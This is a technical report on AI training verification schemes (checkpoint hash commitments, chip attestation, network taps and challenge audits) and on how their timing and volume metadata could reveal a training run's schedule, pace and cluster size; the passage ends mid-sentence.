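# What the metadata of AI training verification reveals: checkpoint commitments, attestation logs and verification requests

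## The records that training verification produces and who sees them

AI training verification is a set of proposed methods for one party to show another that it trained its AI models within agreed rules. The rules might come from a national regulator or a treaty between governments, and could cap the computing power used for a single model or require safety tests before release. The parties distrust each other. A company does not want to hand its model to a regulator, and neither the United States nor China would hand one to the other. Most proposals therefore let the owner keep the models, training data and code. Only short records pass between the parties: fingerprints of files, signed messages from chips, and an inspector's requests with the answers to them.

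Nobody can reconstruct a model from such records, but anyone who receives them can see their metadata, meaning their number, timing, size, sender and order. A rival might use patterns in this metadata to work out when a training run began, how often it crashed or how many chips it used. How much a rival could learn depends on what a verification system sends out and to whom.

Much of the work on this subject goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), and this report uses that paper's names for the two sides. The Prover develops the model or runs the data centre, and has to show that it kept the rules. The Verifier checks the Prover's claims, and may be a government, a treaty body or an auditor. Shavit assumes that a dishonest Prover would break a rule only if it could still look compliant afterwards. An Observer is anyone who sees the records without their contents.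 The Verifier is an Observer, and the chip maker, an eavesdropper on the network and the reader of a public log may be too.

### One run, followed to the audit

Suppose a developer trains a large language model on 4,096 chips for fifty days. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training changes slightly at each step using a new batch of data. Machines break down during such a long run, so the training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. Saving one every three hours produces 400 checkpoints, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

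The developer computes a hash of each completed checkpoint. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find another file with the same hash. The 32 bytes that the developer sends to the Verifier are therefore a commitment, which fixes the checkpoint without revealing it. The checkpoint is called the preimage of the hash. If the developer later alters the preimage, its hash will no longer match the value on the Verifier's disk. All 400 commitments take up 12,800 bytes.

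A file of several terabytes is awkward to handle whole, and the Verifier may want to look at only a small part of it. A Merkle tree lets the Verifier check one part without the rest. The developer cuts the checkpoint into, say, 4,096 pieces and hashes each piece. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048 values, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains after twelve rounds. The root commits the developer to all 4,096 pieces. To show later that a given piece was among them, the developer provides the piece and the twelve neighbouring hashes (384 bytes in total) on its path up the tree, and the Verifier recomputes the root.

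During the run, the chips also send attestation reports, which are messages that identify the chip and the software or firmware (low-level software that controls the hardware) it runs. The chip signs each report with a secret key that never leaves it, so anyone with the matching public key can check that this chip produced the report and that nobody altered it on the way. The Verifier wants these reports because a Prover could otherwise install doctored firmware that leaves part of the work out of the logs. Since an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, Shavit's proposal adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips.

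The audit may come weeks later. The Verifier picks some of the commitments at random and demands their preimages; such a demand is a challenge. The developer has meanwhile kept a training transcript, the record of data, settings and checkpoints that lets someone recompute parts of the run. It brings the relevant files into a secure environment, in Shavit's version a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments, which is an exact test. Then it repeats a stretch of the training. It loads a checkpoint $W_i$, feeds in the recorded data for $k$ steps and arrives at its own version, $W'_{i+k}$, of the next checkpoint. Hardware noise keeps two runs from agreeing to the last digit, so here the test is only whether the two versions lie close together:

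$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the noise and the number of steps. The Verifier learns whether the tests succeeded but does not see the files.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the Verifier checks only a random sample of the records. If a share $p$ of the records is false and the Verifier checks $n$ of them, it hits at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In the example, a developer who falsified one stretch in twenty would have about a 90% chance of being exposed once the Verifier had repeated 45 of the 400. The sample hardly has to grow for very large sets of records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 challenges reveal a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence,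 however many records there are. These probabilities hold only if repeating a stretch always exposes a false record, and this assumption is the weak point of the scheme. The test comes from earlier work on "proof of learning", and later researchers found ways to forge records that pass it. Shavit leaves a version that resists forgery as an open problem.

### Why a hash hides contents but not its own arrival

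How well a hash hides a file depends on how hard the file is to guess. An Observer who knows that a file is one of ten candidates can hash all ten and compare. Model weights are safe from this because, by Shavit's estimate, one chip's share of them has far more than $2^{10^6}$ possible values, even after every weight is rounded to a single bit. Short pieces of text are easier to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chatbot that sends one token (a word or part of a word) per message, with a separate hash for each message. The vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so the Verifier could hash every possible message in advance and read the chatbot's answers. Even with several tokens per message, a single specialised chip at the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens in a month. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least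 ten tokens in a message or hashing a hundred network frames together. A developer who commits to a short settings file has the same problem, and the usual solution in cryptography is to append a long random number before hashing.

None of this hides a hash's arrival. The recipient still knows that somebody sent it, when it came and over which link, and the Verifier needs to know these things. A commitment binds the Prover only if it arrived before the Prover learned what the Verifier would ask about, so somebody has to record the time. Cankaya and colleagues strip timestamps out of the messages, because a sender could hide information in the last digits, but in their design both sides still record when a hash reaches them. The Verifier also needs to know the source, because a hash from an unknown machine proves nothing about what any particular machine did. Cankaya, in *A System Overview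 for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts on the Verifier to notice when hashes stop coming, because the Prover might have shut the monitors down.

Encrypting the link would hide the hash values from an eavesdropper, who could still count the messages. Removing the metadata altogether is harder because part of the verification depends on it.

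### Who sees which records

The example produced three streams of records. The first consists of commitments, which are hashes of checkpoints, training transcripts, chip memory or network traffic. The second consists of attestation reports from individual chips. The third consists of requests and answers between the Verifier and the Prover, including challenges and the verdicts from the secure environment. The chips may produce commitments and attestation reports for as long as they are running, while the Verifier decides when to send a request.

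| Observer | Commitments | Attestation reports | Requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Hash values, arrival times and senders | Full reports | All of them |
| Chip vendor | Only if it runs the server that collects them | Full reports, where its own server checks the signatures | No |
| Network eavesdropper | Number, size and timing of encrypted messages | Number, size and timing of encrypted messages | Number, size and timing, if they leave the site |
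| Reader of a public log | Whatever the Prover or the Verifier publishes | Only if someone publishes them | Only if someone publishes them |

The entries follow from published designs, and a real agreement could change several of them. Cankaya, for example, leaves open where the Verifier's equipment would be. If it were inside the data centre, an eavesdropper outside would see much less. The public log is the most speculative case. Shavit suggests that responsible companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs to help start an industry standard, which would also let every competitor see the hashes.

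Some of what an Observer learns this way is disclosed by agreement rather than leaked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. By that definition, information leaks when it reaches someone without authorisation, and anything the Prover agreed to hand over is a disclosure. The same distinction applies in Cankaya's design, where the system releases only what the parties settled in advance. An audit that finds nothing wrong might release no more than the hashes that the Verifier had challenged.

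Whether information counts as an agreed disclosure or a leak depends on the agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and use among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Under a treaty that limits how many chips a country may use for training, the Prover has agreed to disclose the number of chips. Under a rule that only requires safety tests, the same number would be a leak if the Verifier worked it out from the hashes. The definition from Baker and colleagues does not fit this second case well, because it is mainly concerned with theft. The Prover authorised the Verifier to receive the hashes but not necessarily to infer the number of chips from them, and the definition does not settle whether that inference needed authorisation.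 An agreement would need to specify this.

### On-chip logging and network taps

On-chip logging, Shavit's own design, places the monitor in the chip's firmware. At random moments the firmware freezes the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the Prover's storage and hashes the copy to produce a snapshot hash. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand, but they can be rare. In the paper's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. The firmware can keep the hash in a part of the chip's memory that nothing else can write to, and the Verifier reads it when it inspects the chip. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it straight to a server that the Verifier trusts, and stay frozen until the server acknowledges receipt. Both options depend on chipmakers to approve only firmware that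 keeps the log. Shavit concedes that firmware has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to remain exempt.

How much an Observer can learn depends heavily on whether chips store their hashes or send them to a server. If the hashes are stored on the chip, the Verifier sees only those from the chips it inspects. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within a month of its end with 90% probability. If the hashes go to a server, the Verifier gets a live feed from every monitored chip. Shavit recommends on-chip storage for practical reasons where a data centre has no outside connection, but it also reveals much less.

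The other family of designs monitors the network cables instead of the chips. A network tap copies or intercepts the traffic on a link. Cankaya and colleagues place a tap between the data centre and the outside world, where it hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the Verifier only the hashes, while the Prover stores the traffic. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the Prover a copy of whatever goes to the Verifier. The Prover can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving, and a device under its control re-times the hashes so that their spacing cannot carry a hidden message. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another proposal from 2026, also routes all traffic through a device, which records commitments to encrypted traffic. The Verifier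 then challenges randomly selected outputs.

Packet boundaries don't match file boundaries, so a single tap hash may cover the end of one file and the beginning of another. Cankaya therefore allows the Prover to supply a manifest that lists which commitments belong to which files or jobs, with labels as plain as "file download". The manifest makes challenges more precise and gives the Verifier information that the hashes alone would not. The number of hashes is also a choice. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a tap hashing every network frame separately would produce 200 million hashes a second for a cluster of 100,000 chips serving a chatbot. The tap could instead hash a month's traffic together and send one value, but the secure environment would then have to recompute a month's work to check it.

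Cankaya and colleagues designed their taps for chatbots, and taps suit training less well. During training, the heavy traffic stays inside the cluster, where the chips exchange updates over one internal network and write checkpoints over another. A tap on the cluster's outside connections does not record a checkpoint that never leaves. Cankaya thinks a Verifier would need either a perimeter as large as the whole training cluster or taps on those very fast internal networks, probably with random sampling of the light in the fibres. The working paper does include checkpoint commitments in a list of rules that the United States, China and others might adopt. Developers would have to lodge commitments to all their checkpoints, and to the training data used between them, with at least one independent body. On-chip logs or taps could then be used to show that the list of checkpoints was complete.

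### What is in use at the end of 2026

Attestation reports are the only one of the three streams in commercial use. Baker and colleagues describe some versions of the underlying chip security as already common, because it also protects against ordinary hackers. Confidential computing, a hardware feature of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, shields data during processing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it good enough at limited scale for claims about low-sensitivity computations, but expects that claims about the most sensitive ones will need a few years of intense work.

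Governments' concern about chip smuggling is now expanding the use of attestation. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming which chips a customer has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese account that relays reporting by The Register, software collects readings of power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with a certificate built into the chip and sends them to Nvidia's attestation server. If that second-hand description is right, Nvidia is already a well-informed Observer of its customers'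 chips. Power readings are contents, and someone who has them hardly needs metadata to tell when a chip is busy. Neither account mentions checkpoints or training records, and Nvidia's stated purpose is to stop smuggling.

The law lags behind the product. The Chip Security Act would require some means of verifying where chips are, but in mid-November the US Senate was still considering it for the annual defence legislation, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements in place of signals from the chips.

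Checkpoint commitments and audits by challenge remain proposals. Cankaya and colleagues call their device conceptual and say it still needs empirical validation, though its parts exist. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading network. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and network monitoring until research advances considerably. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about the timing. They think data centre verification is possible within a few years, given serious effort, special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. For now, any figure for what a stream of training commitments reveals is therefore either calculated from a design or measured on another kind of system.

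No US–China pilot of these methods appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Within the two countries, current inspection powers and proposals rely on people rather than hashes. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, a China analyst explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms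 of companies that offer AI services to the public, while placing independent evaluators inside American laboratories is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not a regulation.

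## What the timing of checkpoint commitments shows about a training schedule

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and sends the Verifier its hash straight away. An Observer cannot open the checkpoints but can note when each hash arrives. For an invented run, the notes might look like this:

| Period | Hashes arrive |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March, 09:00 | None |
| 1 March, 09:00, to 21 March, 09:00 | Every 60 minutes |
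| 21 March, 09:00 to 18:00 | None in between |
| 21 March, 18:00, to 10 April, 18:00 | Every 75 minutes |
| After 10 April, 18:00 | None |

The first hash dates the start of the run to within one interval. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) counts the network's starting weights as the first checkpoint. If the developer does the same, training began at 09:00. Otherwise the first hash comes after the first 500 steps, and training began at about 08:00.

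Training paused during the nine-hour gap between hashes on 21 March, but for slightly less than the full nine hours. The checkpoint behind the 18:00 hash took 75 minutes of work, so if the developer resumed from the 09:00 checkpoint, it did so at about 16:45. A breakdown can also cause a gap like this, but the hashes after this one come at a different pace, which suggests that the developer stopped on purpose, changed some settings and began a new stage.

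The end of the run is hard to recognise at first. The hash expected at 19:15 on 10 April does not arrive, and for the next several hours the Observer cannot distinguish this from the earlier pause. After two or three days without a hash, the Observer can be fairly confident that the run is over.

### From the interval to the time per step

If the developer commits every $K$ steps, the interval $\Delta$ between two hashes is

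$$\Delta = K\tau + \sigma$$

where $\tau$ is the time per step and $\sigma$ is any time for which training stands still while the software saves. If saving takes almost no time, $\tau$ is simply $\Delta/K$. An interval of 60 minutes, or 3,600 seconds, means 7.2 seconds per step, and one of 75 minutes means 9 seconds. Each step now takes 25% longer. The Observer can also count the steps: 480 intervals in the first stage and 384 in the second make 432,000.

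The Observer needs to know $K$ to calculate the 7.2 seconds but not the 25% increase, because $K$ cancels when one interval is divided by the other. The time taken to save each checkpoint also has little effect on the percentage. If each save paused training for two minutes, the ratio would be 73/58, an increase of about 26%.

Much smaller changes would also be visible, because a long run provides many intervals. Suppose the intervals vary at random with a standard deviation of one minute. The average of a day's 24 intervals is then accurate to about 12 seconds, so a slowdown of 2%, which adds 72 seconds to each hourly interval, would show up within a day or so.

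The cause of a slowdown is much harder to establish. The developer may have made the batches a quarter larger, in which case the run processes as much data per day as before. It may have switched to longer contexts, so that the model handles more text at once. A typical language model compares each token with the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the context. If the comparisons took up a quarter of the computation, doubling the context length would make each step 25% longer, even with the same number of tokens in the batch. Or the developer may have removed a fifth of the chips. With perfect scaling, 3,277 chips take 75 minutes to do what 4,096 chips do in 60. Verification can also slow a run down. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every training step, and reports steps up to 1.19 times as long on a model with two billion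 weights.

A rival would draw very different conclusions from these causes. A larger batch is a routine setting, but the loss of 800 chips might mean that the developer has started another project. The rest of the run can help identify the cause. If the interval falls back to 60 minutes after three days, a hardware fault is a good guess. A lasting change right after a pause looks more like a new stage of training.

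Knowing what the developer counts between checkpoints also helps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) assumes a checkpoint after each fixed quantity of data rather than a fixed number of steps. Under that rule, a larger batch means fewer steps per checkpoint, and the interval stays roughly the same. An Observer who knew the rule and saw the interval rise to 75 minutes could largely rule out larger batches as the cause.

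### When each protocol sends its records

Most published protocols for checking a training transcript would not give an Observer a list like the one above, because the Prover sends nothing until training has finished. In Berghoff's scheme, the Prover puts the settings, the order of the data and the checkpoints into one hash tree and signs the root. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, have the Prover save the weights every $k$ steps, encrypt the whole record so only the Verifier can read it, and publish it after training. They suggest adding a timestamp or using a public ledger, so nobody else can copy the proof and claim to have published it first. An owner worried about copying would publish quickly, so the one visible date is probably close to the end of training.

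In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the Prover hands over the transcript at verification, which might be months later. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the Prover's certificate lists one hash per recording interval. If the Prover posts the list all at once, an Observer can count the intervals but cannot tell how long any of them took.

Even these protocols can reveal the stages of a project. Under Jia and colleagues' protocol, a model that starts from existing weights needs an earlier published proof for those weights. A developer that trains a general model and then fine-tunes it would therefore publish a proof for each stage. The two dates would show the order of the stages and roughly the longest the fine-tuning could have taken.

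*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model. Before training starts, the customer publishes the task on a blockchain, including the number of steps $N$, the number of steps $s$ between saved states, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. The company posts two Merkle roots only after it has trained the model, one for the final model and one for the saved states. The protocol then picks the intervals to audit, using a random value generated after the roots are posted.

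Anyone can therefore read the plan for the run, but the only dates available are when the task was published and when the roots appeared. Suppose the customer published a task of 18,000 steps and the roots appeared five days (432,000 seconds) later. The steps took at most 24 seconds each on average. The true average could be lower, since the company may have waited a day before starting. An Observer would not notice a pause on the third day or a slow second half.

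At the other extreme, *Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, describes a system that produces a signed record for every update of the weights and links each record to the previous one. The developer's software sends the records to a public verifier website as the run goes on, so whoever receives them gets an arrival time for every step without needing to know $K$. Some steps will look slow only because the system repeats a random sample of them as a check (1% in Liu and Sharma's tests). Those tests covered models with 100 million to two billion weights, so the system has not yet been shown to work on the largest models.

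Choi and colleagues trained a small language model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The results below apply the different rules to a run with the same length and checkpoint interval, and are calculated from the designs, not measured.

| How the Prover sends records | Arrival times | What an Observer could work out |
|---|---|---|
| One proof after training (Jia and colleagues) | 1 | Latest possible end |
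| Task before, roots after (Su and colleagues) | 2 | Earliest start, latest end, upper limit on average step time |
| Checkpoint hashes sent live | 19, with the starting weights | Start, longer pauses, end, average step time for each 1,000 steps |
| Every update sent live (Liu and Sharma) | About 18,000 | Start, pauses, end, time of each step |

### Why a commitment after the run hides the pace

A Prover can commit to 400 checkpoints by sending a hash of each one during training, or by sending a single Merkle root after training but before the Verifier chooses what to check. The root binds the Prover just as firmly, but an Observer learns much less from it. A hash contains no record of when the Prover computed it, so an Observer can infer the pace of training only from the 399 intervals between hashes sent live, which a single root doesn't provide.

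Liu and Sharma chose streaming because their certificates are large and they did not want to keep them on the training machines. They point out that a developer could instead write the certificate to a local disk without changing the verification procedure. Streaming exposes the step times, so a developer who cared about secrecy could choose local storage.

Local storage would still reveal some timing information. The certificate contains a timestamp in its opening record and a record for each update. Someone who received the file after the run could divide the time since the opening record by the number of updates to get an upper limit on the average time per update, as in OVIG. The Verifier would also know that a run had started, even if it received nothing else until the end, because Liu and Sharma's security argument assumes that it registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as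 a failure. Otherwise a cheat could keep restarting until the random checks missed the false steps.

Some Verifiers will still want live records. If a treaty caps the size of a training run, a root that arrives after the run has ended comes too late to stop a violation. Live arrival times would also help against a trick that Berghoff describes, in which a dishonest Prover reports an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but took many more and used the extra ones to train on forbidden data. With one root for the whole run, the Verifier cannot be certain of the number of steps without repeating that stretch of training. If the hashes had arrived live, a stretch that took three times as long as its neighbours would be an obvious one to check, though a breakdown might also explain the delay.

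### The end of training and the date of release

A rival may care more about when the finished model will be released than about the pace of the run. Waiting until after the run to commit does little to hide the release timing. A root that covers the final model marks the end of training more clearly than a halt in a stream of commitments, which could be another pause.

To predict the release date from the end of training, the rival has to guess how long the developer will spend on fine-tuning, safety tests and preparing the product. The natural guide is the time between the last commitment and the launch for each of the developer's earlier models. Suppose those gaps were 100, 130 and 190 days (the numbers are invented). If the commitments for a new model stop on 1 June, the same gaps would put its launch between 9 September and 8 December. That range is useful as a warning, but it is wide,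 and three cases are a weak basis for it. The developer might also cut its testing short, hold the model back or never release it. The range would narrow if the commitments also covered fine-tuning, because the last one would then come closer to the launch.

A rival could predict when training will end if it knew both the planned length and the current pace. Neither of the 2026 protocols necessarily reveals both. Under OVIG, the developer publishes the number of steps in advance but sends nothing during the run, while under *Training Witnesses* it sends every step but doesn't have to announce a total. If a system combined the two, a rival that saw 6,000 of 18,000 steps take 40 hours could easily predict that the remaining 12,000 would take about another 80.

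### Where the arithmetic fails

Calculations of step time assume that the developer saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, $K$. If $K$ is constant but unknown, the Observer cannot calculate the absolute step time or the total number of steps, but can still compare the step times of different stages. If $K$ changes, the Observer cannot make that comparison either. A developer that went from saving every 500 steps to every 625, perhaps to save disk space, would produce the same rise from 60 to 75 minutes between checkpoints without any change in training speed.

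Many developers may prefer to save checkpoints at fixed time intervals, as in the fifty-day run described earlier, with a checkpoint every three hours. The interval stays at about three hours however long the training steps take, so an observer can't infer their speed from it, but can still see when the run starts, pauses and ends.

Berghoff's scheme allows any spacing between checkpoints and keeps the step counts inside the hash tree, where an Observer cannot read them. If a developer using the scheme sent its hashes live, a two-hour interval followed by a 40-minute one might mean that training had sped up or only that the developer had saved early.

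Events can also trigger commitments. In *Training Witnesses*, the system makes a separate commitment for a full checkpoint only when the developer chooses to output one. The timing of these commitments therefore reflects the developer's decisions, such as when to save a copy for testing. Several in quick succession near the end of a run might mean that the developer is comparing candidates for release. Committing to full checkpoints only at chosen times does not protect the developer as long as the record of each update also goes out.

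The random snapshots in Shavit's on-chip design hide the step time most thoroughly. A chip is equally likely to take a snapshot in any given minute, regardless of when it took the last one or how long the training steps are, so a 25% slowdown would leave the pattern unchanged. If 4,096 chips each took a snapshot every ten days on average and sent the hashes to a server, one hash would arrive about every three and a half minutes, which would show that the monitored chips were running. The hashes might not even show when a training run began or ended, since they could keep arriving at the same rate when one job finished and the next one started.

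## Estimating cluster size from restarts and checkpoint intervals

Hardware failures cause some of the gaps in a stream of commitments, and they are more frequent in larger clusters. An Observer who can tell when a run has crashed can therefore estimate how many chips it uses, without receiving records from individual chips. The Observer can also estimate this from the time between checkpoints, because developers have a reason to save more often when crashes are frequent. Both methods require hashes that arrive live during training and a failure rate that the Observer has to take from another cluster.

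### From a broken chip to a gap in the log

Large models usually train synchronously. Each chip does its share of a step, the chips exchange results, and none starts the next step until all have finished the current one. If one chip fails, thousands of others sit idle. The developer's software replaces the faulty machine and loads the last checkpoint onto every chip, and the chips repeat the steps they had taken since that checkpoint.

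Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint and sends its hash every 30 minutes, and a restart takes 10 minutes. A chip fails 20 minutes after the 12:00 hash. Training resumes at 12:30 from the 12:00 checkpoint, so the next hash arrives at 13:00 instead of 12:30. A failure lengthens an interval by the restart time plus the lost work. The lost work ranges from nothing to a full interval and averages half an interval, so in this example an interval with one failure lasts between 40 and 70 minutes. If ordinary intervals vary by only about a minute, every interval with a failure would stand out.

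Some logs would also show a repeated segment. If a Prover committed to every step but saved a full checkpoint only every 100 steps, a crash would make the run repeat steps that the Observer had already counted. If the records include step numbers, the same numbers would appear twice.

A long interval can come from a slowdown instead of a crash. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which background tasks and network anomalies slowed training by about 35% on average, and *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. If each step took 35% longer, a 30-minute interval would grow to about 40 minutes, about the same length as an interval with a crash soon after a save. But a 72-minute slowdown would stretch about two intervals in a row, while a single crash stretches only one.

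### Counting restarts

Let $m$ be the average number of chip-hours between failures. A cluster of $N$ chips that runs for $T$ hours uses $NT$ chip-hours and should fail about $NT/m$ times. An Observer who has counted $r$ restarts can turn this around:

$$N = \frac{r\,m}{T}$$

The best-known value of $m$ comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common chips for AI training) had 419 unexpected interruptions. The run totaled 21.2 million GPU-hours over that period, or about 50,700 per interruption. If $m$ is rounded to 50,000, ten restarts in 120 hours would suggest a cluster of about 4,200 GPUs.

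Ten restarts give only a rough estimate. If failures are random and independent, a count of $r$ restarts has a standard error of $\sqrt{r}$, which is about 32% of the count when $r$ is ten. One standard error either side gives a range of roughly 2,800 to 5,500 GPUs, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2,000 to 7,700. The error falls to 10% after 100 restarts. The fifty-day run on 4,096 chips described earlier would have about 98 failures, so the Observer would reach that precision only as training ended. A run the size of Llama 3's would reach 100 restarts in 13 days.

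Verification designers already use the same arithmetic to predict failures from cluster size. Cankaya and colleagues predict from the Llama 3 figure that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, though they treat this only as an order-of-magnitude guide because their cluster serves a chatbot. They suggest that the Verifier look for suspicious failure rates, since a dishonest Prover could fake failures to send hidden messages. A Verifier who doesn't know the number of chips can estimate it from the failure rate.

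The Observer also has to decide which restarts to count. Besides its unexpected interruptions, Llama 3's run had 47 planned ones, for firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or data. If the Observer counted all 466 stops but used the value of $m$ for unexpected ones, it would overestimate the cluster by 11%. *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of training runs, also lists stops caused by software running out of memory, calculations producing invalid numbers, and staff adjusting settings or moving machines to other work. A careful developer would schedule a planned stop just after a save, so that no work is lost. An interval only slightly longer than usual is therefore more likely to contain a planned stop than one nearly twice the usual length, but the Observer can't be sure in any single case.

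The length of a run's downtime is a poor guide to cluster size. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), staff training the Spanish-led Salamandra models had to submit a new job by hand after every error, so a crash in the middle of the night might leave a much longer gap than the same crash at noon.

### How much the failure rate varies

More data reduces the counting error but not an error in $m$. If the true value of $m$ is half what the Observer assumes, the estimate will be twice the true cluster size, however many restarts are counted.

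The largest public study of this question is *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), which analysed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters of 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. The clusters share the same basic design, but the larger had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days and the smaller 2.34. With eight GPUs per server, that is one failure per 29,500 and 82,100 GPU-hours respectively. The paper suggests that heavier workloads on the larger cluster may explain part of the difference.

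The rate also changed over time, and an outsider would not know about the changes or their causes. On the larger cluster, the 30-day average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year, so $m$ varied between about 77,000 and 11,000 GPU-hours. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few machines with bad network links caused a spike the following summer. Engineers also added new health checks, which raised the recorded rate by catching faults that had probably been there before.

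*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 83,500 GPU-hours per interruption, a clear improvement on Llama 3. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 30,000 GPU-hours per failure. If failures grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, there would be one about every 50 minutes. The paper presents the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, so this figure is less reliable than the one for 32,000 GPUs. If it is right, $m$ depends on the size of the cluster, but the formula assumes that $m$ is the same for clusters of any size.

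Failure rates from older runs add to the spread. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, records one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM on 384 GPUs, and more than 40 interruptions in two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. The table applies each rate to the same observation of ten restarts in 120 hours.

| Run or cluster that supplies the failure rate | GPU-hours per failure | Estimated GPUs |
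|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | Under 8,300 | Under 700 |
| Meta research cluster, 16,000 GPUs | 29,500 | 2,500 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | 32,000 to 65,000 | 2,700 to 5,400 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 4,200 |
| Meta research cluster, 8,000 GPUs | 82,100 | 6,800 |
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 7,000 |

The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of failure, since the OPT-175B count includes all infrastructure problems and the BLOOM count includes only failed GPUs. An Observer would have the same difficulty, because a log of hashes doesn't record why a run stopped. Even within Kokolis and colleagues' paper, the figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure, but its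 fitted failure rate for large jobs implies nearly 29 hours.

Meta's published figures can also be used to test the method on clusters of known size. Suppose a rival had taken $m$ = 50,000 from Llama 3 and watched the later job on 32,000 GPUs. It would have seen about nine restarts a day and estimated 19,000 GPUs, about 40% too few. For the cluster of 100,000, which had one failure every 18 minutes, it would have estimated 167,000, or 67% too many. Within a month the counting error would have been only around 6% in the first case and 2% in the second, so the rival would have had good statistical grounds to trust both wrong estimates. Both would have been wrong even though the rival started with unusually good data, a detailed failure record from the same company.

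Clusters of new chips are probably the hardest to judge. The Salamandra team began training on a cluster that had not yet entered production, and reported that this made faulty GPUs more likely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers of Nvidia's B200 chips. Early problems included programs that failed to compile because other software did not yet support the new hardware. An Observer who applied a mature cluster's failure rate to such a cluster would overestimate its size.

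Failures are also not always independent. Kokolis and colleagues saw one job on 1,024 GPUs fail and restart 35 times. If that had happened within five days, the formula would have given an estimate of 14,600 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. The Observer might infer from closely bunched restarts that one bad machine was responsible, but would struggle to distinguish a machine that fails once every few days from a larger cluster.

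### The estimate from the checkpoint interval

Saving too often wastes time on saves, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each crash. Let $\delta$ be the time for which training stops during a save, $\tau$ the training time between saves and $M$ the average time between failures of the whole cluster. The share of time lost to these two causes is roughly

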